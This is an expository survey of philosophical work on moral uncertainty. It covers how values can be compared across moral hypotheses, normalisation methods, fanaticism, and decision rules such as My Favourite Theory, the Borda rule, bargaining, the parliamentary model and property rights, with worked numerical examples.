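Some philosophers conclude that values cannot be compared across hypotheses. James Hudson imagines someone who thinks that either pleasure or self-realization is the only good. She is sure one of the two is worthless, so she can hardly believe in an exchange rate between them. John Broome thinks averaging an amount of well-being with an amount of well-being per person is like averaging a distance with a speed. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, splits the sceptic's challenge into three questions: what a comparison across hypotheses would mean, whether any such comparison is true, and what would make it true.

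The sceptical conclusion seems too strong. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people compare how wrong an act is on different moral views all the time. It makes sense to say that the duty to give to the poor is much stronger if Peter Singer is right than if he is wrong, or that Laura once thought stealing from big corporations a minor wrong and now thinks it outrageous.

Still, a natural way of matching units can give alarming results, an effect philosophers call swamping. The sum of happiness matters on total utilitarianism, and happiness per person matters on average utilitarianism. Hedden considers counting one unit of the total as equal to one unit of the average. Suppose a policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from 1 to 0.5. The total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by only 0.5. An agent unsure between the two views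 should therefore support the policy unless her credence in average utilitarianism is at least about 12 billion times her credence in total utilitarianism.

### Normalising by range or variance

One response is to rescale every hypothesis so that its values have the same spread. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every hypothesis. Variance normalisation, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend, equalises the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation:

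- Range: V′(A) = V(A) / (highest value − lowest value)
- Variance: V′(A) = (V(A) − mean) / standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is optional because it only shifts the zero point. If a hypothesis gives every option the same value, both methods leave it unscaled, since the formulas would divide by zero and its scale doesn't affect the choice.

In the example above, both hypotheses have a mean of 1. The squared distances from it are 4, 1 and 1 on H1, which gives a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. On H2 they are 1, 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. After variance normalisation the values are roughly 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 on H1, and −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on H2. Range normalisation turns them into 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0.5, 1. With equal credences, the averages are:

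| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Range | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A and C tie |
| Variance | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.26 | C |

The two methods differ because range normalisation ignores where B lies within the range. B is at the bottom on H1 and in the middle on H2, so H1's values are more spread out relative to their range. Variance normalisation therefore shrinks H1 more, which amounts to setting k at about 1.73 instead of 1.5.

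The case for variance normalisation starts from the principle of equal say, which is that hypotheses with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. Range normalisation seems to violate this principle when one hypothesis sorts options into two classes. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarian view on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist view on which every act is either permitted or forbidden. She could save her family by lying to a murderer, which the absolutist view forbids. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Range normalisation therefore implies that she should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

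Equalising other gaps, such as the one between the best option and the mean, fails differently. For example, most options might be about equally good and a few terrible on one hypothesis, while a second hypothesis reverses the sign of every value. The two should have equal influence, but this method gives one more than the other.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. In the first, a value function is a point in space with one coordinate for each option. A function that gives every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so the distance to the nearest such function measures a hypothesis's influence. For both H1 and H2, the nearest one is (1, 1, 1). H1 is √6 (about 2.45) away from it, and H2 is √2 (about 1.41) away. With a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, so hypotheses at equal distances have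 equal variance.

This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the argument supports range normalisation. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. The straight-line measure is the only one in this family that treats all directions in the space alike, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't make it obviously correct.

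Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power. It starts from complete uncertainty about how the agent will divide her credence. For every hypothesis, a tiny increase in her credence in it should improve her decision by the same expected amount, as measured by that hypothesis. If the agent uses the same scaling to make decisions and to measure the improvement, only variance normalisation achieves this. If one counts only how often the extra credence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options. In the example, this method and the one based on the median both give a tie between A and C. Variance normalisation's choice of C therefore depends on details that the loose idea of equal say does not settle.

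Even if variance is the best measure of spread, we still have to choose which options to measure it over. The example used the narrow version of the method, which includes only the options in the decision at hand. This treats each decision as equally important according to every hypothesis, although a choice about whether to lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Narrow methods can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in successive decisions. The authors prefer a broad version that covers all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by her fundamental prior credences, which are those she has before any evidence. Hardly anyone could calculate this, but the authors reply that they are describing which choice is correct, not a procedure for finding it.

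The other question is whether hypotheses should have equal say. It's less clear how one could be unfair to a hypothesis than to a person. If little is at stake according to a hypothesis, it seems the agent should represent it that way. The three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how hypotheses really compare. They argue for equal say mainly as a way to choose when no true comparison exists, or when the true one would give some hypotheses too much influence.

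### Matching what the hypotheses share

MacAskill and colleagues think that normalisation is wrong as an account of how hypotheses really compare, because it ignores their content. Take two forms of utilitarianism that agree completely about humans. On one, animals have no value, and on the other, an animal's life is worth half a human's. It seems obvious that human lives have the same value on both:

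| | Only humans count | All sentient creatures count |
|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

If these are the only options, range normalisation reduces the right-hand column to 0, 20 and 100, so the same hundred humans are worth a fifth as much if animals count. Variance normalisation does little better, making them worth about 22. Someone who became convinced that animals matter would be better described as finding more at stake in the world than before, but under both methods she would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

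The alternative is to match units using something the hypotheses agree about. Jacob Ross suggests finding two options whose difference in value is undisputed and treating that difference as equally large on each hypothesis. Christian Tarsney defends a similar method. If someone is sure that pleasure is valuable and unsure only whether beauty is too, pleasure should have the same value either way.

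This works well when one hypothesis only adds a single value to the other. Riedener doubts that it works in many other cases. He asks what it would mean for pleasure to have been half as valuable if beauty had also had value, and why the world should contain such facts. Tarsney replies that people already rely on similar facts when they are unsure only about descriptive matters. Someone deciding whether to press a button that may save five people or kill ten assumes that the value of pleasure doesn't depend on what the button does. But that assumption follows from an ordinary view about pleasure, such as that its value depends only on its intensity and duration. Such a view doesn't settle what pleasure would be worth if a different view of value were correct.

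Many pairs of hypotheses also have little in common. If one is about pleasure and the other about keeping promises, it's hard to see what could make a broken promise as bad under the second as 25 hangnails are under the first. Tarsney accepts that groups of comparable hypotheses may be few and small. Other pairs can be matched in more than one way, with opposite results. Total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person, and matching them there produces the swamping Hedden describes. Matching their stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead makes average utilitarianism swamp the total view in almost every real decision.

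MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale, on which degrees of choiceworthiness are real quantities that exist independently of any hypothesis, much as masses exist independently of kilograms. A related idea is that each hypothesis includes a claim about how strongly people should feel. Two versions of the pleasure view can rank everything identically even though a hangnail warrants extreme disappointment on one and mass torture warrants only mild regret on the other. Riedener thinks that people who hold the two versions differ only in temperament, and that neither need be wrong about anything. MacAskill and colleagues have a stronger example, in which nobody has rights on one form of utilitarianism, while on another everyone has rights against being killed and equally strong rights to be saved. The two forms have the same structure, but it makes sense to say that people have a dignity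 on the second that they lack on the first. This suggests that a hypothesis can contain more than a ranking, though it doesn't show how to put a number on the difference.

### Deriving comparisons from overall judgments

In his own account, Riedener derives the common scale from judgments about which options are better in light of the agent's uncertainty, whereas the usual approach starts with the scale and uses it to judge options. In the first example, suppose that A and C are equally good overall for someone with credence p in H1. Then 3p = 2k(1 − p). If this happens at p = 0.5, k is 1.5. If it happens at p = 0.4, k is 1.

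He makes this general with a representation theorem for hypotheses about the goodness of outcomes. Its basic objects are prospects, which assign a probability to each combination of a hypothesis and an outcome. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each hypothesis ranks prospects over outcomes in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The overall ranking, which takes account of uncertainty about values as well as facts, satisfies the same axioms.
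- Take two prospects with the same probabilities for the hypotheses. If they are equally good on every hypothesis with positive probability, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it is better overall.

The axioms require the ranking to be transitive and complete. They also require it to be continuous, so that no prospect is so good or bad that mixing in a small enough chance of it always reverses a preference. The fourth axiom, independence, says that if X is better than Y, mixing each with the same chance of a third prospect keeps the order. If all three conditions hold, there is a function u such that one prospect is at least as good overall as another exactly when its total is at least as high:

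Σ p(i, x) × u(i, x)

Here p(i, x) is the probability that hypothesis i is correct and outcome x occurs. For each i, the function also represents that hypothesis's own ranking. It is fixed except for the choice of one unit and one zero, which all the hypotheses share. Riedener then stipulates that calling two differences in value on different hypotheses equal means that they count equally in the overall ranking. The argument resembles John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, with hypotheses in place of people.

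The axioms rule out some kinds of risk aversion. Suppose that X is worth 0 on one hypothesis and 31 on another, while Y is worth 30 and 0, and the agent has equal credence in each hypothesis. If she is averse to risk, she might average the square roots of the values. X then scores about 2.78 and Y about 2.74, so she prefers X to Y. But a coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 15 on the first hypothesis and 15.5 on the second, and scores about 3.90, so she prefers the toss to X. Independence forbids this combination of preferences, so someone who likes the toss because it spreads the risk will reject the axiom and with it the theorem.

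The theorem also covers prospects that nobody will ever face. The outcomes of some depend on which hypothesis is correct. For example, a demon who knew the true values might build a button that helps an animal if animals count and a human otherwise. Riedener replies that such prospects are at least conceivable, so a theory should be able to rank them.

This explains what a comparison means but doesn't show that any comparison is true. To argue that some are, Riedener imagines someone with 99% credence that the welfare of all animals counts and 1% that only human welfare does. They must choose between a million mammals living long lives of agony and one person getting a hangnail. The hangnail is clearly the better choice, even though it is worse if only human welfare counts. If no comparisons held, then whenever the hypotheses disagreed about two options, neither option would be better overall,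 and uncertainty about values would leave almost every decision open.

On Riedener's constructivist account, comparisons between value hypotheses are true because they result from reasoning well about one's evidence, not because they describe an independent realm of facts. He grounds them in norms for reasonable belief, such as keeping one's credences simple, changing them no more than new evidence requires, and making them cohere. Someone who has always believed that only pleasure is valuable, and now thinks beauty might be too, has no reason to revise her view of pleasure, so she should treat pleasure as equally valuable on both hypotheses. These norms can also guide comparisons between hypotheses with less in common. Suppose someone begins to think that harming is especially bad, and suspects that a lack of kindness in her childhood made her overrate kindness. She then has some reason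 to give kindness a lower value on the new view than on the old one.

This is more flexible than matching shared content, but it makes the comparisons depend on a person's history, so two people with the same credences today might rightly compare the same hypotheses differently. Riedener accepts this because people's starting points also affect what they should believe about other things. A more serious problem is that the norms rule out absurd comparisons but seem unlikely to yield a precise number when two hypotheses share little content. It's also unclear how to tell which change of belief about values is smaller without already having a scale that covers both hypotheses.

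### Asking what the agent would want

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks that the trouble comes from taking the numbers from moral theories in the first place. Decision theory normally uses the agent's own desires. He therefore replaces an option's choiceworthiness on a hypothesis with how much the agent desires it on the supposition that the hypothesis is correct:

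ED(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × d(A given Tᵢ)

A lottery winner wants to give money away. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and helping her family is worth 10. She has credence 0.6 in a view that puts family first, on which the values are 40 and 60. Expected choiceworthiness favours the charity by 424 to 40. But suppose she cares about more than morality. If the impartial view were correct, the strength of her desire might be 50 for the charity and 40 for her family. If her desires match the values on the family view, the charity scores 44 and her family 52, so she should help her family.

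Makins argues that there are no separate scales to match, because one person's desires all belong to one mind. The method can also include views that provide no numbers. The Ten Commandments include no measure of how bad lying is, but someone can still suppose that they are correct and ask how much she would want to avoid lying. Giving a little credence to a high-stakes view leads to swamping only if the person has extreme desires on the supposition that the view is correct.

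Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which one evaluates things, and that it makes sense to compare options only from the same standpoint. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across suppositions. For example, they can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. The parallel is imperfect, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 on every supposition and desires have no such fixed points. But people seem to compare desires across suppositions too, as when they want to go to the beach much more if it is sunny than if it is raining.

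The larger problem is that the proposal changes the question. Makins is concerned with instrumental rationality, which means pursuing one's ends effectively, whatever they are. Someone who would hardly care about malaria even if the impartial view were correct can ignore the charity without being irrational in this sense. But a conscientious agent wants her desires to be proportional to what is at stake. To know how strongly she should want something under each hypothesis, she needs to know how the stakes compare, which was the original problem. Makins also concedes that swamping returns if moral judgments necessarily override all other motives.

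### Hypotheses that only rank options

So far, most of the hypotheses have assigned numerical values and lacked only an exchange rate between their scales. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr calls finding this rate the easy problem and is optimistic about solving it. The hard problem arises when a hypothesis gives only a ranking, which can't be averaged with the values from other hypotheses.

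Carr objects that an agent who uses only the rankings of every hypothesis throws away information that some hypotheses provide. Carr also objects to giving evenly spaced numbers to the options on a purely ordinal hypothesis, because this invents information.

Carr also doubts that any credible moral view is purely ordinal. Such a view could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't capture that the two donations barely differ and that the bombing is much worse than the smaller donation. She finds this absurd. A more plausible view would support some comparisons of how large these differences are and leave others open.

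She represents each such view with a set of value functions instead of one. The values themselves are indeterminate, so the set isn't a list of candidates for some unknown precise value. Similarly, the best answer for the latitude of Chile is a range, 17 to 56 degrees south, because Chile doesn't have a single latitude. The less a hypothesis settles about how large differences in value are, the more functions its set contains.

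For a purely ordinal hypothesis, the set of functions is so large that it rules out very few options. Suppose H2 in the first example says only that C is better than B and B is better than A. Some functions in the set make A best on average, and others make C best. Only B is never best, because C is as good as B on H1 and better on H2. Carr accepts that the rules that work in such cases generally forbid only options like B. If that seems too permissive, she suspects the hypothesis wasn't purely ordinal.

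### Tiny credences and huge stakes

One hypothesis can dominate the average even when all the hypotheses are on a common scale. If an agent has credence c in a hypothesis on which two options differ in value by D, that hypothesis contributes c × D to the difference between the options' averages. However small c is, a large enough D outweighs all the other hypotheses. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a hypothesis with very low credence determines the choice.

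Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give an example in which a rescuer in a burning building has time to enter only one of two rooms. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, and the right room certainly contains one:

| | Utilitarian view (0.99) | Duty-based view (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
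| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The rescuer should enter the right room despite being 99% confident in a view that favours the left. With these values, a credence of just over 0.011% in the duty-based view would be enough to favour the right room.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any starting set of hypotheses and options, one can add hypotheses with at most that much total credence that determine the ranking of the options even when all the other hypotheses disagree. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low, by making the stakes on the added hypotheses large enough.

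Infinite stakes create a worse problem. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost sure that he should lie, but has a little credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Lying then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity. If he also has some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, not lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity too. If someone has some credence in views on which an act is infinitely right and some in views on which it is infinitely wrong, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

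Ross considers either accepting the fanatical conclusion or giving absolutist views zero or infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help when the rule gives no answer, and zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever support absolutism, which seems overconfident about a view Kant may have held. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, so whatever solves it there should also solve it for values. For example, nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven reached only by going to church.

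That reply shows that fanaticism is no special reason to ignore evaluative uncertainty. But the parallel is incomplete, because the size of the stakes across hypotheses depends partly on how one matches their units. Doug could assume that the two views agree about how bad lying is, rather than about how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then have only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view, and the lie would be a small wrong on both views, easily outweighed by the value of ten lives on the other view. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to match the views on the value of saving a life, but a modest credence in the alternative matching is enough to make lying the better choice.

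Normalisation removes the huge stakes directly, but the narrow version removes too much. When there are only two options, range and variance normalisation both make the gap between them equally large on every hypothesis, so the option favoured by more total credence always wins. The rescuer would enter the left room. But the diner with 0.3 credence that eating meat is seriously wrong would order the steak, even though part of the appeal of averaging was that it counted against ordering it.

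Broad variance normalisation remains somewhat sensitive to stakes, and therefore somewhat fanatical. If all of a hypothesis's stakes lie in options that make up one part in 100 million of the agent's prior, those options can be about 10,000 standard deviations from the rest. Even a 0.01% credence in the hypothesis can then strongly affect a decision involving those options. The method also fails for hypotheses whose values have infinite variance.

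Szabo and colleagues propose changing the average instead. A trimmed average discards the highest and lowest evaluations of each option, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end. A 10% trim removes the duty-based view's evaluations, so the rescuer enters the left room. Trimming prevents fanaticism about hypotheses with credence at or below the chosen level, but not about those above it. Ranking options by their credence-weighted median value avoids fanaticism completely. However, any hypothesis with more than half of the agent's credence then determines the ranking, however much is at stake on the others, so the diner would again order the steak.

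We could also bound the value functions, so that no option's value can go above an upper limit or below a lower one. A hypothesis with a tiny credence can then contribute only a tiny amount to an option's expected value, provided that the limits are on a common scale, since changing a hypothesis's unit also changes its limits. MacAskill and colleagues note that bounds have serious drawbacks. Near the upper limit, additional good adds almost no value, so whether a sacrifice to save lives today is worthwhile could depend on how many people lived happily in the distant past. A bound also misrepresents total utilitarianism, on which each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before.

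## Rules that need no common scale

An agent who can't find a common scale for her value hypotheses, or doesn't trust the one she has, could use a rule that never compares values across hypotheses. Some of these rules have her follow a single hypothesis, and others simulate a vote, a negotiation or a market among all the hypotheses.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example on which the rules disagree. Kira is ordering dinner and divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism on which only the best available option is permissible, and the fourth simply forbids eating pork:

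| | Only human welfare counts (0.4) | Vertebrates count too (0.3) | All animals count (0.1) | No pork (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

### Following one theory or one option

Under My Favourite Theory, an agent should act on the hypothesis in which she has most credence. Kira should therefore order the pork pie, though she is 60% confident that this is wrong. Under My Favourite Option, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible. That probability is 0.4 for the pie, 0.5 for the linguine and 0.3 for the curry, so by this rule she should order the linguine.

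What My Favourite Theory recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has 9%, so under this rule she should follow egoism, even when all ten versions condemn what egoism recommends. One could count the ten as a single theory, but they may disagree about other choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the ten clearly belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Until someone states that principle, it will be unclear in many cases what the rule recommends.

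My Favourite Option avoids this problem because it adds up credence across theories, but it can go round in circles. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three hypotheses:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A can be better than B on two of three hypotheses, while B is better than C on two and C is better than A on two. Someone who always prefers the option that is better on most hypotheses, and who starts with A, will pay a little to exchange it for C, then a little more to exchange C for B and B for A. She then has A again and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this worse than anything that happens to followers of My Favourite Theory, who can be exploited in this way only if their favourite theory itself has circular preferences.

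The usual objection to both rules is that they ignore how much is at stake. In Gustafsson's version, an agent has slightly more credence in T1 than in T2, and ε is a positive number below ¼:

| | T1 (½ + ε) | T2 (½ − ε) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3 + 4ε |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both rules recommend going up. But compared with going down, going up gains only one unit if T1 is correct and loses three if T2 is. At a credence of 0.6 in T1, going down therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 4 compared with 3.4 for going up.

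A defender of My Favourite Theory can reasonably reply that this objection depends on a common scale. If we represent T1 with 50 and 40 instead of 5 and 4, going up has the higher average. Gustafsson accepts this reply. He defended My Favourite Theory in a 2014 paper with Torpman, and his later argument against it does not depend on a common scale.

### Scoring by rank

The Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century voting method, uses each hypothesis's whole ranking of the options. Under each hypothesis, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in that hypothesis, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

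Suppose that she has credence 0.51 in a hypothesis that ranks A above B above C, and 0.49 in one that ranks B above C above A. Then:

- A: 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × (−2) = 0.04
- B: 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × 2 = 0.98
- C: 0.51 × (−2) + 0.49 × 0 = −1.02

B wins because it never ranks below second, whereas My Favourite Theory picks A. But if C becomes unavailable, A scores 0.02 and B −0.02, so A wins although nothing about A or B has changed. With only two options, the Borda rule always agrees with My Favourite Option, so its choices between pairs of options form the same cycles.

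The Borda rule also ignores the size of differences within a single hypothesis. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, has a compromise option that is nearly the best on both of her hypotheses. The rule uses only its rank, second of three, so with equal credences all her options tie at 0. If her credence that only human welfare counts rises to 0.51, the rule implies that she should give the whole vial to the human. MacAskill and colleagues hold that the right rule depends on how much information the hypotheses provide. A rule based on rank makes most sense when they provide only rankings.

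### Bargaining between hypotheses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the differences within each hypothesis without comparing them across hypotheses. They imagine a negotiator for each hypothesis and apply a standard solution from bargaining theory, which goes back to John Nash. It requires a disagreement point, which in an ordinary negotiation is what happens if talks fail. The agent then chooses the option, or the lottery between options, that maximises this product:

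(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ(A) is the value of option A on hypothesis i, dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point on that hypothesis, and pᵢ is the agent's credence in hypothesis i. The product applies only to options at least as good as the disagreement point on every hypothesis.

Suppose that A is worth 1 on H1 and 0 on H2, C is worth 0 and 1, and B is worth 0.7 on both. Let the disagreement point be the worst available value on each hypothesis, which is 0 in both cases. With equal credences, the products are:

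| | H1 | H2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B ranks first, and does so for any credence in H1 between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying every value on H2 by 100 would multiply every product by 10 and leave the ranking unchanged, so the rule needs no common scale. Under the same rule, Susan should split her drug.

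When a trade union and an employer bargain, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail. Value hypotheses don't actually bargain, so nothing comparable settles where their disagreement point lies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst value on each hypothesis, a lottery over the options that are best on each hypothesis, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences, and some independent benchmark such as doing nothing. The choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a hypothesis on which A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and the disagreement point is worth −1,000. On the remaining 1%, B is worth 1, and A and the disagreement point are both worth 0. The rule then selects B, because on the first hypothesis both options are so far above the disagreement point that the difference between them has little effect. Bargaining can therefore still be fanatical,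 though it is less prone to this than averaging.

With only two options, the rule gives the same answer whether the stakes are high or low. If the disagreement point is the worst value on each hypothesis, that answer is a lottery that gives the best option on each hypothesis a chance equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. The diner with 0.3 credence that eating meat is seriously wrong should therefore order the steak with probability 0.7.

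The rule's advice can also depend on how one divides up a decision. Jenny has two choices to make. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality:

| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
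| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as one decision, bargaining leads her to let two die and reduce the risk of extinction, which is almost the best outcome on both views. If she decides them separately, she should toss a coin for each. All four rows are then equally likely, so her expected value is 0 on both views instead of the 9 she could have had. Only a model of all her decisions at once would avoid dividing them arbitrarily, and nobody can construct one.

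Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also examine a possible advantage of bargaining, which is that it can support splitting money between two charities even when each extra dollar does the same amount of good. Many people who can't decide between two charities want to do this. But bargaining equally supports a lottery that sends all the money to one charity, provided the odds match the proportions of the split, and people who want to split their money would probably be less content with the lottery.

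In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, which sets the common scale by equalising the spread of values. They thought the best reason to disagree was bargaining's resistance to fanaticism. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the published version of their paper, leaves open which approach is better.

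### A parliament of hypotheses

The parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom first suggested, adds voting to bargaining. Each hypothesis has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Without this deception, a majority could ignore everyone else. Because the delegates expect a lottery, even a small group has something to offer in return for a compromise.

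Kira's parliament would have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Most of them strongly oppose the pork pie, a few strongly oppose the linguine and none strongly opposes the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the curry to win. This is an informed guess, because the model doesn't specify the negotiations precisely enough to calculate the outcome.

Proponents of the parliamentary model count its ability to find compromises as an advantage over averaging. Suppose that A is worth 10 on one hypothesis and 1 on the other, B is worth 1 and 10, and C is worth 5 on both. No choice of credences and exchange rate makes C best on average, but a parliament might settle on it. However, a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5.5 on each hypothesis, so C is a poor compromise if a toss is possible and risks are evaluated by expected value on both hypotheses.

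Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament can make cyclic choices, as My Favourite Option can. They also acknowledge that if it takes decisions one at a time, the resulting series of choices can be worse on every hypothesis than another available series. Delegates could avoid this by settling all of a lifetime's decisions in one session, but an agent could hardly work out what they would agree to.

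### Property rights

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* replaces the parliament with a market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's money and time, in proportion to her credence in that hypothesis. These agents can spend their shares, trade them and make contracts. The decision-maker should carry out the combination of actions that the agents choose once they have made all the deals they want.

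Lloyd begins with a donor who has 60% credence that global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and 40% that charities for future generations are. He thinks she should split her money 60:40, and the property rights approach gives the same split. Suppose that, on each hypothesis, a dollar does 5 units of good if it goes to the better cause and 1 if it goes to the other, and that the two scales match. On average, a dollar then does 3.4 units of good if it goes to global health and 2.6 if it goes to future generations, so by expected choiceworthiness she should give everything to global health. Bargaining yields a 60:40 split only under certain assumptions about risk. If the global health hypothesis has one kind of risk aversion that Lloyd describes, and the disagreement point is a lottery over who dictates the choice, its share falls to about half. He sees no reason why an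 attitude to risk should have this effect.

Agents representing different value hypotheses can use trade to compromise, as well as to divide resources between their favourite goods. Suppose the decision-maker has equal credence in two hypotheses and gives each one's agent 50 of 100 units to spend on X, Y and Z. A unit spent on X is worth 10 on the first hypothesis and −10 on the second, a unit spent on Z is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second, and a unit spent on Y is worth 9 on both. The total value is 0 on both hypotheses if each agent buys its favourite good, but 900 on both if they agree to buy only Y.

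Contracts can also cover later choices. In another of Lloyd's examples, one hypothesis has most at stake in today's decision and the other in tomorrow's. Without a contract, the total value is 750 on each hypothesis. If each agent gives way on the decision that matters less to it, the total is 1,100 on each.

Lloyd rules out any deal that leaves an agent worse off than no deal would, and any deal that another would improve on for one agent without making others worse off. From the rest, he tentatively chooses the deal whose lowest ranking by any agent is highest. This requires only rankings, so it works for hypotheses that don't evaluate risks by expected value. For indivisible choices, the agents own lottery tickets instead of money, and they can trade those too.

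Proportional division may be only a bad habit, like the mistake investors often make of spreading their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider happens to offer. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the donor survives reflection better than any similar intuition about facts. He also argues that moral and factual uncertainty differ. Someone who bets repeatedly on dice can expect her luck to average out, but if she is wrong about morality, she will be wrong every time she faces the same choice. This difference is real but may not matter much here, because Jill should avoid the possibly fatal drugs even if she will only ever treat one patient.

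The approach has a drawback if comparisons between hypotheses are possible after all. Suppose the donor comes to think that a hundred times as much is at stake if the second hypothesis is correct. Under this approach, she should still divide her money as before, as long as her credences stay the same. Lloyd denies that such comparisons make sense.

### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson's later argument against My Favourite Theory works entirely within each hypothesis. An agent has credence ½ in each of T1 and T2. She knows that someone has just published a powerful argument for one of them, but not which one. When she reads it, her credence in the favoured theory will rise to ½ + ε, where ε is again below ¼. Let it be 0.1. The choice she then faces depends on which theory the argument supports:

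```
Start: credence 0.5 in T1, 0.5 in T2
│
├── (chance 0.5) argument favours T1: T1 0.6, T2 0.4   [node a]
│     ├── up:    5 on T1, 1 on T2
│     └── down:  4 on T1, 4 on T2
│
└── (chance 0.5) argument favours T2: T1 0.4, T2 0.6   [node b]
      ├── up:    1 on T1, 5 on T2
      └── down:  4 on T1, 4 on T2
```

At node a, her favourite theory is T1, on which going up is better by 5 to 4. At node b it is T2, on which going up is again better by 5 to 4. Under My Favourite Theory, she should therefore go up at either node.

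Now evaluate that plan from the start, on the assumption that T1 is correct. The argument is then more likely than not to favour T1. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that it does is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6. Always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The case is symmetrical, so the results are the same on the assumption that T2 is correct:

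| Plan | Expected value if T1 is correct | Expected value if T2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at both | 4 | 4 |
| Up at both | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Always going up is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 for any ε below ¼. The agent doesn't know which theory is correct, but she knows that on both theories the plan she will follow is worse than another she could follow. This conclusion depends only on comparisons within each theory, so rescaling either theory wouldn't change it.

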